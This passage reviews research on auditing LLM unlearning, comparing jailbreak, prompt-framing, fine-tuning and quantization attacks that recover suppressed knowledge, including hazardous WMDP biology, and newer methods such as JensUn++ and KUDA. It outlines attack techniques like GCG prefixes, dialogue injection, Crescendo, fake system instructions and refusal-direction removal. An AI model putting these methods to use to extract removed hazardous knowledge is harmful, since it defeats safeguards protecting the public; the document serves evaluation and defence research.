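In 2024, Lynch and colleagues ran an early battery of eight tests on Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model, with the original Llama 2 for comparison. Six checked for knowledge that had survived unlearning. The other two measured side effects and compared the unlearning with a simpler method.

Four of the six robustness tests used the Familiarity score. GPT-4 grades each continuation of a Potter-related prompt from 0 to 3. A grade of 3 counts as 1 point, a grade of 2 as 0.2 and lower grades as 0, and the score is the average of these points. The unlearned model scored 0.09, which was 77% below the original, so the original must have scored about 0.4.

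| Robustness test | What the researchers did | Result for the unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian | Familiarity stayed below the original's, though both models scored much lower than in English |
| Jailbreak prompts | Tried one prompt that claimed expertise and one that appealed to sympathy | Familiarity rose modestly |
| Background text | Added the first book's opening lines or a summary of the series | Familiarity rose modestly |
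| Fine-tuning | Trained on 800 or 8,000 sentences from the first three books | With 8,000 sentences, Familiarity came close to the original's usual score |
| Trivia | Asked 1,239 questions, as short answers and with two options | It beat the original on short answers and nearly matched it on two-option questions |
| Probes | Trained a probe at each layer to find the right one of two answers | Probes read easy answers as well as they did from the original |

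The translation result is weak evidence of forgetting, because the original model also did badly in Spanish and Russian, leaving little for a translated prompt to recover. Fine-tuning may have re-taught some of the material, because the training sentences came from the books. Lynch and colleagues gave the original model the same training, and it still did better than the unlearned one.

The trivia results are the best evidence that the knowledge survived. In the two-option version, the model only has to write A or B, so training it to avoid the books' vocabulary doesn't conceal any remaining knowledge. The short-answer result is odd, though, since unlearning is unlikely to have taught the model more about Harry Potter. Some of the difference probably comes from the grader or a change in how the model writes.

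The probe result is less convincing than it looks because the wrong answers in the easy questions were less plausible and less related to the books, so a probe could succeed by picking whichever option sounded more like Harry Potter. On hard questions, supervised probes did somewhat worse on the unlearned model than on the original, but on both models they were more accurate than the original model's own answers. Unsupervised probes were barely as accurate as those answers, and their results varied from layer to layer.

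To test a simpler method, Lynch and colleagues told both models to act as if they knew nothing about the books. This lowered the original's Familiarity, but by less than unlearning had. To check for side effects, they wrote 45 to 50 prompts on each of five related subjects: English mythology, Dungeons and Dragons, the production of the Potter films, *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Wizard of Oz*. Familiarity fell in four of the five. A developer who wanted to remove the whole franchise might want the model to know less about the films, but probably not about English mythology.

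Reporting these two tests separately from the other six makes sense. A model that has lost its knowledge of mythology may still retain all its knowledge of *Harry Potter*, and a combined score could make that loss look like thorough forgetting of the books.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Testing one model can't show whether different attacks tend to succeed on the same models. *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, a 2024 workshop paper by Che, Casper and colleagues, tests eight removal methods against five prompt attacks and five attacks on activations or weights. The fuller 2025 version, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, uses six attacks on activations or weights, which it calls tampering attacks. It applies each removal method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with WMDP's biology texts as the forget set, and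 saves eight versions of the model per method during training. Including one model released by another team, it tests 65 unlearned models.

The prompt attacks were GCG, the older AutoPrompt, a version of PAIR, one handwritten introduction and a search that favours natural-sounding strings. Each had to use the same text for every question, which makes it harder for the text to contain particular answers. The tampering attacks shifted the embeddings, shifted the activations at layer 5, pruned 15% of the weights, or fine-tuned the model. One of the three fine-tuning attacks used Wikipedia text. The other two used biology papers from WMDP's forget or retain set, with one updating all the weights and the other training a small add-on to them (LoRA).

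Che and colleagues rank methods by an unlearning score:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP accuracy − chance)

General ability is a weighted average of scores on two exams, MMLU and AGIEval, and the conversation test MT-Bench, which counts for half. The score is 0 for the original model and 1 for a model that guesses on hazardous biology questions and has lost nothing else. The table shows the best-scoring version of each method.

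| Method | WMDP biology | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 0.84 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 60% | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 59% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% | 0.95 |
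| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 63% | 0.85 |

RepNoise pushes activations on hazardous text towards random noise, TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and PB&J removes selected directions from the activations. The best of five prompt attacks raised the accuracy of the circuit-breaking model by 2 points, while tampering raised it by 40, so circuit breaking would have looked excellent if the battery had contained only prompt attacks. TAR resisted both kinds of attack, but it scored 0.12 out of 1 on MT-Bench, versus 0.78 for the original model, and often failed to write fluent text.

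Some of the fine-tuning used hazardous papers, which could have retaught the model what was removed. But a single training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and one step on texts that leave out the hazardous subjects could hardly have taught those subjects. The headline claim that 16 steps are enough to undo current methods is imprecise, because the listed settings also include runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 texts.

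### How many different things the attacks measure

Che and colleagues then tested whether the eleven attacks each give different information. They recorded how much each attack raised each model's WMDP accuracy in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each attack, giving more weight to models with higher unlearning scores. They then applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that, added together in different amounts, reproduce most of the grid. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. If the attacks had succeeded independently and by similar margins, three patterns would have accounted for well under half.

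Most of the overlap is among the prompt attacks. Across the 65 models, the correlation between the success of any two of them was between 0.78 and 0.97. A model that resists GCG will therefore probably resist AutoPrompt too, so running both adds little information. The tampering attacks were less alike, and fine-tuning on biology papers differed most from the other attacks. Pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text grouped with the prompt attacks that don't use gradients.

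The 89% figure probably overstates how simple robustness is. Eight versions saved from the same training run resemble each other, so the grid contains far fewer than 65 independent cases, and Che and colleagues decline to treat their p-values as formal tests. All the models also descend from one Llama model. The analysis gives more weight to attacks that change the scores a lot, which here are the fine-tuning attacks.

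Che and colleagues found that vulnerability to harmless fine-tuning was among the better predictors of vulnerability to prompt attacks. But when Fan and colleagues tested 12 unlearning methods, resistance to the adapted GCG attack correlated more strongly with resistance to fine-tuning on the forget set than with resistance to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks such as arithmetic. The studies used different training data, and Fan and colleagues tested only one model per method, so neither result is a good reason to leave either kind of fine-tuning out of an audit.

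### Estimating the success of unseen prompts

A developer who serves a model through an API needs to know how well the best future prompt will work, but the best prompt found so far gives only a minimum. Che and colleagues propose estimating this from tampering attacks such as fine-tuning, which should tend to give an overestimate. For each model, they compared the more successful of the two kinds of biology fine-tuning with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models.

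This is plausible because a prompt can only elicit knowledge already stored in the weights. Fine-tuning draws on the same knowledge, but it can directly change how the model turns that knowledge into output, without needing a prompt that gets around the suppression.

The researchers also tested the idea on a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Only the authors affiliated with the institute knew how it worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat the attack on 60 of the 65 models, down from 64. The drop is small, but one would expect a drop when the attack is new.

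The estimate can still fail. In a parallel experiment on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, a commercial multi-turn attack was generally at least as successful as tampering. Tampering results on WMDP also poorly predicted the models' results on the institute's own biology evaluation. Che and colleagues usually report each gradient-based prompt attack's mean performance over its runs. This may make fine-tuning look like a more reliable upper estimate than it would if compared with the best run.

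An estimate that errs high is useful for deciding whether to release a model, but it is a worse measure of what an API customer would get. For the RMU model, tampering reached 57% and the best prompt reached 34%, and part of that gap may come from knowledge the model learned from the forget-set papers.

### Max-JB and the boundary questions

Diamant and colleagues built their battery, WMDP++, around prompt-based attacks. Its main score, Max-JB, is the highest accuracy that any one of three jailbreak attacks reaches over the whole question set. The first attack is the adapted GCG prefix from Łucki and colleagues. The second, the Dialogue Injection Attack, precedes the question with an invented conversation in which the model has already agreed to cooperate. The third, Crescendo, leads up to the question over several turns. The last two can defeat a learned refusal because models tend to stay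 consistent with the conversation so far.

To measure damage, the battery reuses the boundary questions from the few-shot tests. These are safe, expert-level questions, 100 each for biology and computer security. GPT-5.2 sorted the WMDP questions in each field into 25 categories and wrote four boundary questions for each category. The table gives the biology results.

| Model | Method | Plain WMDP question | Max-JB | MMLU | Boundary questions |
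|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 69.1% | – | 60.1% | 100% |
| | RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| | ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 48% |
| | NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 36% |
| | SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
| | OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 38% |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 65.9% | – | 58.7% | 98% |
| | RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 57.6% | 47% |
| | ELM | 26.6% | 54.1% | 52.8% | 28% |
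| | NPO | 25.3% | 51.7% | 42.3% | 26% |
| | SimNPO | 45.6% | 41.4% | 47.4% | 67% |
| | OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 47.4% | 52.7% | 36% |

On Llama, RMU and SimNPO differ by one point on plain questions and by 32 points on Max-JB. Diamant and colleagues conclude that RMU is by far the most robust method, which holds for these three attacks. But their Llama version of RMU had lost 20 points on MMLU, so some of its resistance may come from general damage to the model. They also did not test tampering attacks, against which RMU is weakest.

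The boundary questions detect damage that MMLU does not. Zephyr with RMU lost about one point on MMLU and 51 points on the boundary questions. However, small models scored 98% to 100% on questions meant to require expert knowledge, so GPT-5.2 may have written easy questions, or options that gave the answer away. A human expert checked the computer-security set, but only other language models checked the biology set.

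A low boundary score also doesn't mean that the model has lost the safe knowledge. The ELM version of Zephyr scored 28% on the boundary questions alone and 93% when the prompt began with answered boundary questions. ELM had suppressed the model's knowledge of safe biology along with hazardous biology, and a few examples restored most of the safe knowledge.

### Eight prompt suites on TOFU

Gupta and colleagues grouped their prompts by framing instead of by algorithm. Their study was apparently a course project, since the acknowledgements thank a professor and two teaching assistants for the opportunity to do it. Each suite had only 40 questions, so one question changes a suite's leak rate by 2.5 percentage points. The table ranks the suites by the share of replies that the judge counted as leaks, from highest to lowest.

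| Suite | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake system instructions | 87.5% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Claimed authority | 82.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Hypothetical framing | 80.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| Text completion | 72.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Role-play | 75.0% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Direct question | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 60.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 82.5% |
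| Multiple choice | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| Average | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |

The direct suite uses the question almost unchanged, and it still succeeded at least 77.5% of the time. Clever framing therefore explains little of the contrast between the attacks' success and the models' high forget quality. Much of the contrast may arise because the two are measured differently. Forget quality compares the model's probabilities with a reference model's, whereas attack success depends on a judge that grades written replies leniently.

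Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and found leaks in only 33 of 1,116 replies, about 3%. They conclude that translation is a smaller risk than adversarial English. But they identified these leaks by word overlap instead of the judge's score, and a correct reply in Arabic would share almost no words with an English answer. The comparison also lacks the original model's score in each language.

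### Choosing attacks that fail for different reasons

The correlations that Che and colleagues measured suggest choosing attacks by how they work. The five sets of three attacks that best predicted the success of the strongest prompt each included at least one tampering attack. Adding tampering to a set of four predictors raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. Tampering did not improve predictions of the average success of the prompt attacks, which predict one another well.

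Audits also benefit from using several attacks because the most effective one can differ between models. Of the three attacks Diamant and colleagues tested, the adapted GCG prefix worked best on every Llama model, while the two conversational attacks left accuracy at about 25%. On the ELM version of Zephyr, the conversational attack Crescendo reached 54.1% and GCG reached 49.3%.

Ordinary changes to a model also belong in the battery, because they can bring back forgotten knowledge without an attack. A common one is quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Fan and colleagues applied four-bit quantization to an NPO model that had unlearned books from MUSE, and its score for forgotten knowledge rose from 2.1 to 30.3. An NPO model unlearned on WMDP stayed at 28% under the same treatment, so an evaluator who had tested quantization only on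 WMDP would have expected no change on MUSE.

Dropping an attack because it failed in one study is risky. Che and colleagues tried translation and prompts with many answered examples, and left both out because they consistently failed. But Doshi and Stickland had found translation to be the most successful test in five of twelve cases, and prompts with answered examples later recovered most of the lost accuracy in Diamant and colleagues' ELM version of Zephyr.

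### Combining the results

Max-JB is the highest score that any single attack reaches across all the questions. This is sensible for multiple-choice tests, because keeping the best result for each question would let lucky guesses accumulate. However, Max-JB omits the plain question, so SimNPO on Zephyr has a Max-JB of 41.4% even though the model scored 45.6% with no attack. Diamant and colleagues also exclude few-shot prompting, with which the ELM version of Zephyr reached 55.8%, slightly above its Max-JB. Both could easily be included in the maximum.

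Averaging over attacks, as Gupta and colleagues do, understates the danger from an attacker who can pick the best one. NPO averaged 72.8%, compared with 87.5% for the original model, but the fake system instructions alone reached 87.5% against NPO. However, with 40 questions the standard error of each suite's result is about 6 points, so the highest of eight will be several points too high by luck. An audit can avoid this by choosing the best attack on one set of questions and reporting its success on another.

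Fan and colleagues rank robustness by how much an attack raises the unlearned model's score. A method that removed little knowledge can do well on this measure because the attack has little to recover. It is safer to report the score after the attack next to the original model's score, as Che and colleagues do.

Che and colleagues also attacked the original model, and prompts raised its accuracy from 70% to 75%, so a few points of the unlearned models' gains may come from better test-taking. Diamant and colleagues left out this baseline, so it is hard to say how complete OrthoGrad's recovery to 62.5% is. None of the four batteries includes results for a reference model that never saw the forget set.

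### Compute and adaptation

By Che and colleagues' count, GCG needed between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes (runs of the model on an input), PAIR 1,920 and pruning 224, while the fine-tuning attacks needed at most 16 forward and 16 backward passes. The passes differ in length, so these numbers compare compute only roughly. Still, an evaluator with little compute and access to the weights will learn most from fine-tuning, and an audit that uses only prompt search is using the most compute-intensive way to find hidden knowledge.

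Adaptive attacks are harder to include in a battery because the evaluator tailors them to each removal method, so the comparison depends partly on how skillfully the evaluator adapted each attack. Using identical attacks on every method makes the results comparable, but those attacks suit some methods better than others. Reporting both sets of results, with the fixed attacks first, takes more work but keeps the two kinds of evidence separate.

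### Why a fixed list goes stale

Diamant and colleagues chose each method's settings by its accuracy on plain WMDP questions and on MMLU, without looking at Max-JB, so their scores show how well the methods resist attacks that weren't used in tuning. Now that the battery is public, a developer can train fifty versions of a model, run the battery on all of them and publish the version with the lowest Max-JB score. Even if all fifty hold the same knowledge, the three attacks will work less well on some than on others, and the developer will have picked the one on which they worked worst.

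Training against the listed attacks makes an audit less reliable, as Patil and colleagues found when their defence against one set of paraphrases failed on new ones. A method can also avoid a listed attack by accident. The GCG attack in WMDP++ tries to match the original model's activations at layers 5, 6 and 7, which are the layers RMU changes. If a method left those layers alone and suppressed the answer at layer 20, the search would lose much of its guidance. The method's Max-JB might then fall even though a prefix optimised for the right layers would work.

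Search-based attacks such as *REBEL* stay useful longer than a list of templates because they write new prompts for each model. But they still have fixed instructions, a fixed budget and a judge that developers can tune against.

A stronger safeguard is to hold some attacks back, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its prompt attack. Che and colleagues also describe a way to check how well a battery's results predict those of attacks outside it, by leaving out one prompt attack and one family of unlearning methods at a time and predicting the missing results from the rest. When attacks are secret, however, outsiders can't repeat the test or see whether a failure came from a flaw in the attack. A published list remains useful for comparing methods and rejecting those that fail it, but a pass is weaker evidence the longer developers have had the list.

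## Unlearning methods trained to resist elicitation

Developers who expect such audits can train models to resist elicitation during unlearning. Early attempts worked best against the attacks they were designed to resist. Yuan and colleagues' adversarial training lowered leakage but did not stop attacks using strings they had optimised themselves, and Patil and colleagues' defence against rephrasing failed on new paraphrases. When Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a model against probes on its hidden states, it leaked only slightly less over 64 replies than a model trained with NPO.

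Four newer methods are claimed to resist elicitation better than older ones. JensUn++ has the lowest leakage, and Peleg and colleagues used it to reduce worst-case accuracy to 3%. Much of that reduction came from the training data, which also helped most of the older methods.

### Varied training questions

Peleg and colleagues listed 25 facts to forget for each of four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. The training set contains direct and reversed questions about every fact, while indirect questions appear only in the test set. One language model reworded the training questions and a different one reworded the test questions, so an unlearned model can't pass by recognising the style of the training questions.

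The retain set is just as varied. It has 16 tiers of related topics, which run from other facts about the shuttle Challenger, such as the year of its first flight, to unrelated accidents and space missions. The five most distant tiers appear only in the test. Other retain questions copy the form of a forget question but change the subject, such as one asking how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Others reuse a word, such as one asking the depth of Challenger Deep in the Pacific Ocean. During training, each forget question is paired with a retain question in the same format. The model therefore can't use format or vocabulary as a shortcut to tell the two sets apart.

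To measure the effect of the data, Peleg and colleagues also trained models with each method on a narrower set, which had only direct forget questions and retain questions on related topics. The table shows results for the Challenger topic on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Forget accuracy is the worst case over all question types, and retain accuracy is an average. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem, and JensUn, by Singh and colleagues, is the predecessor of JensUn++.

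| Method | Forget, narrow training | Retain, narrow training | Forget, varied training | Retain, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 51.1% | 100% | 51.1% |
| GradDiff | 16% | 23.8% | 4% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% | 40.8% | 12% | 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% | 39.5% | 36% | 46.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 46.9% | 100% | 49.8% |
| JensUn | 12% | 45.7% | 0% | 49.1% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 47.1% | 0% | 50.5% |

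Part of NPO's improvement was expected, because the varied set contains the reverse questions it had failed on. But NPO also leaked fewer facts on direct and indirect questions together, 12% instead of 28%, although neither training set contained indirect questions. RMU did not improve. Raising its learning rate tenfold lowered worst-case accuracy only to 76%, and by then its MMLU score had fallen from 58.0% to 23.5%.

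### How JensUn++ works

JensUn++ trains the model to refuse forget-set questions. For Llama, the refusal is "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." Peleg and colleagues found the main part of this sentence by asking the original model about things nobody could know, such as what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on a particular day.

Both losses use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

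JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

Here m is the average of p and q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure of difference. JS can't exceed log 2, so the forget loss is bounded above and below, unlike the gradient ascent loss. On retain-set text, the loss compares the model's next-token probabilities with the original model's. On forget-set text, it compares them with a distribution that puts all the probability on the refusal's next token. The first token of the refusal carries half the total weight, because a model that starts its reply wrongly never reaches the later ones.

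The most relevant addition for elicitation is prefix mixing. In half of the training examples, the refusal immediately follows the question. In the other half, the first i tokens of the true answer come before the refusal, with i chosen with probability proportional to 1/i. For a three-token answer, about 27% of all training examples include one answer token, 14% include two and 9% include all three. This trains the model to stop and refuse after it has begun to answer. It targets the leaks that Reisizadeh and colleagues found when sampling picked an unlikely first token of the answer.

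JensUn++ also rescales the forget loss during training by the ratio of the forget and retain losses' gradients. Without this step, the forget loss dominates at the start, when the model still matches the original on the retain set, and has less influence later.

### What JensUn++ achieved

Peleg and colleagues then removed the four topics one after another, which could allow knowledge of earlier topics to return. The table shows averages over the topics for the same Llama model. The adversarial questions are in French or Spanish, or use role-play and other jailbreak techniques, and none were used to train or tune any method. The closest facts are those in the first retain tier.

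| Method | Worst-case forget accuracy | With adversarial questions added | Gibberish replies | Closest facts kept | All retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 96% | 0.4% | 44.0% | 53.2% |
| GradDiff | 38% | 40% | 84.1% | 17.3% | 47.4% |
| PDU | 33% | 35% | 79.6% | 30.7% | 51.8% |
| NPO | 29% | 29% | 25.3% | 24.0% | 43.3% |
| JensUn | 14% | 16% | 77.2% | 25.3% | 50.0% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 3% | 0.0% | 38.7% | 51.6% |

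JensUn++ leaked three of the 100 facts, all from the last topic. When Peleg and colleagues removed all four topics at once, JensUn++ leaked between 0% and 10% across three models of up to nine billion parameters. The next best method leaked between 4% and 20%.

Avoiding gibberish is useful in practice. Methods that only suppress an answer don't constrain what the model outputs instead. In one test about a real celebrity, the GradDiff model responded with made-up allegations of abuse.

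Removing the topics still damaged some neighbouring knowledge. Accuracy on the closest facts fell by 5.3 points on Llama, about four questions out of 75, and by 9.4 points on Ministral, a Mistral model of similar size. The damage was much smaller than after narrow training, when the model trained with JensUn++ answered none of the closest questions about Challenger.

The adversarial questions may have had little effect because they are weak probes, though Peleg and colleagues take the small effect as a sign that the forgetting generalises. The questions added two points or fewer to every method in the table, including NPO and PDU, which leaked about a third of the facts and may have been suppressing many of the rest. Because the questions recovered little more from those models, they can't show that JensUn++ has less to recover. A search that rewrites its questions after each failure, as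 *REBEL* does, would be a harder test.

There are also signs that JensUn++ suppresses the facts rather than removing them. With the plain refusal, more of them came back after fine-tuning than when the word "Unfortunately" was added. If the facts had left the weights, the wording of the refusal should hardly matter. The model also scored 0% on reverse questions such as which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. A model that had learned about the shuttles but not the accident would sometimes guess Challenger, because there were only a few shuttles.

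A uniform refusal may also help a search like Au and colleagues' find what the developer removed, since a sentence that always begins with the same word would be easy to spot. An advantage of the refusal is that it resembles what the original model says when it doesn't know something.

### Elastic Robust Unlearning

Sui, Ren and colleagues (2025) argue in *Elastic Robust Unlearning of Specific Knowledge in Large Language Models* that preference-optimization methods such as NPO use too rigid a reward, and they replace it with an "elastic" one. They also apply refusal feature ablation during unlearning. This removes from the activations the feature that makes a model refuse, so the model presumably has to learn to withhold the knowledge without relying on its ordinary refusals. Ablation should take less computation than Yuan and colleagues' adversarial training, which has to search for a harmful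 change to the activations at each step, because the change that ablation makes is known in advance.

Sui and colleagues report that their method improves on the next best by 9% on WMDP's biology questions. They report that it "maintains 83% performance" after an attacker fine-tunes the model on 1,000 samples. For comparison, fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless samples fully restored the biology knowledge of all three models that Łucki and colleagues attacked.

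The 83% is therefore promising evidence about what knowledge remains in the weights, but it doesn't measure elicitation by prompts. If the samples contained hazardous biology, the model would have relearned some of the knowledge from them, and the method would be more robust than the figure suggests.

### Hallucination-Guided Unlearning

Most methods need a forget set. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, instead use a model's unsupported statements to find what to suppress:

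1. They select 512 prompts on which the model is uncertain and a trusted collection of documents offers little support, and sample an answer to each.
2. They mark the words that the documents don't support and that the model gives low probability over repeated runs.
3. They trace the marked words to individual neurons, using each neuron's activation multiplied by its effect on the word's probability. They keep the top 1% in each layer.
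4. They train a gate between 0 and 1 for each of these neurons, which reduces its activation. The training lowers the probability of the marked words and penalises any change on ordinary text.

It isn't clear why this method would remove true facts. On TOFU, the supporting documents include reference answers, so the method would count a correctly remembered answer as supported and be less likely to mark it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing accurate content for removal requires a separate signal, such as a policy or a record of where the text came from.

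They tested four ways of recovering the knowledge and report the "worst-case recovery" for each, shown here in per cent. Au and colleagues recovered prompts forgotten with methods including LUNAR. RapidUn weights parameters according to the influence of the training data.

| Test | NPO with a KL penalty | LUNAR | RapidUn | Hallucination-Guided Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 39.6 | 33.7 | 30.1 | 27.8 |
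| Several turns | 45.2 | 39.4 | 34.8 | 31.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 53.6 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 38.4 |
| Different temperatures | 47.1 | 41.0 | 37.3 | 33.5 |
| MMLU | 55.0 | 56.6 | 57.1 | 57.7 |

Zhang and colleagues don't define recovery or name the benchmark. The MMLU scores match those in their WMDP results for Zephyr, so the table probably describes the same models. If recovery means accuracy on WMDP's four-option questions, 38.4% is about halfway between guessing and the original model's average of 52.6%, and the NPO model's 53.6% would mean full recovery. If it means the share of lost accuracy that came back, the new method's accuracy under jailbreaks would be only about 35%. Either way, jailbreaks recovered a substantial amount of the lost accuracy, and the new method's lead over RapidUn is 4 points or less.

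Other results suggest that the knowledge is still in the model. The method leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who receives the gates as separate numbers can recover the original model by setting them to zero. A developer could make this harder by merging the gates into the weights. When Zhang and colleagues restored the gated neurons' original activations, 62.8% of the target behaviour returned, compared with 8.7% for the same number of other neurons. This was presumably a partial restoration, because the method changes nothing else and restoring every gated neuron at once would bring back all of the behaviour.

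In a separate test, they removed economics from Zephyr, and accuracy on economics questions fell from 60.2% to 14.2%, where random guessing would give 25%. Unless the test counted missing answers as wrong, a score that far below chance means the model was avoiding the right option and so could still recognise it. Accuracy on econometrics, which the model was meant to keep, rose from 45.6% to 52.7%. Unlearning economics is unlikely to improve a model's econometrics, so this result needs independent checking.

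### KUDA

RMU pushes activations towards a single random direction, which an attacker can remove. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, instead push the activations away from wherever they were:

forget loss = −(2/β) × average of log σ(β × (1 − cos))

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the new and original activations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. σ is the same function as in linear probes, and β is a positive constant. The loss falls as the similarity falls. The method changes only the feed-forward weights of a few neighbouring layers that a separate analysis identifies as important for storing facts. It also removes from each update most of the part that would change the model's response to retain-set text.

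Fang and colleagues tested robustness on MUSE, which has reference models. One attack used the prompt from *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* that tells a model to focus on the most important words in a question. This prompt raised RMU's accuracy above the reference model's, while KUDA's stayed below it. Rounding the KUDA model's weights to four or eight bits also recovered no evident knowledge.

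The comparison with a reference model makes this better evidence than a raw score after an attack, at least for the Harry Potter books. Before the attack, the KUDA model scored 26.7 on questions about the books and the reference model scored 28.9, so the KUDA model behaved roughly like one that had never read them. On the news articles, the scores were 0.3 and 33.3. A model that fails questions that a model that never saw the articles can answer from general knowledge has been suppressed or damaged on the topic. It could easily stay below the reference under attack while still retaining the facts.

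### Tests run by the inventors

All the results above come from the teams that developed the methods. RMU also looked robust in its developers' tests, but it failed against attacks that other researchers designed around how it works. Adding adversarial training to RMU did not protect it from Che and colleagues' tampering attacks either.

An attacker with the weights could adapt to JensUn++, which teaches a refusal, by looking for the direction in the activations that produces the refusal and removing it. An attack on KUDA could start from Łucki and colleagues' adapted prefix, because KUDA changes layers 6 to 9 of Zephyr, close to the layers that RMU changes. Peleg and colleagues and Fang and colleagues have published their code, so others can try these attacks. Zhang and colleagues have not released theirs, which makes their recovery figures much harder to check.

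The tests are also limited in scale. The models have between three and nine billion parameters, and the results for JensUn++ cover only 100 facts. Its training needs a list of the facts and several ways of asking about each one. A developer can write such a list for one historical event or one person's medical history, but probably not for everything that would help someone misuse biology. The training doesn't teach the model to refuse questions about facts that aren't on the list. The other three methods were tested on WMDP, which is broader, but there is weaker evidence that they resist prompts.

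### Models that never learned the material

Filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology, avoids the problem of suppression. If the filter catches everything, rewording a question or using a jailbreak can't bring out the filtered facts, because the model never learned them. An attack can still raise the model's score through lucky guesses, practice at the question format or hints in the prompt.

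Filtered models can look less resistant than unlearned ones. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit-broken models scored lower than filtered ones when the prompt included answered examples or a research abstract. But when Che and colleagues tampered with a different circuit-broken model, it regained most of its accuracy, so it had kept much of the knowledge despite its low scores under prompting. An evaluator who simply picks the model with the lowest score after an attack could therefore pick one that suppresses knowledge over one that lacks it. JensUn++'s 0% score on reverse questions could lead to the same mistake.

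Filtering requires the developer to know what to exclude before training begins, and the model can learn some of the material from any relevant document that the filter misses. Filtering also removes whole documents, so excluding a page about the Challenger disaster may also remove its description of the shuttle's earlier flights. If a person asks for their medical history to be deleted from an existing model, filtering means training that model again, whereas JensUn++ needed about an hour and a half of training for each topic. Only methods that change the existing model are realistic for such requests, while filtering is better suited to a broad hazard that the developer can identify in advance.
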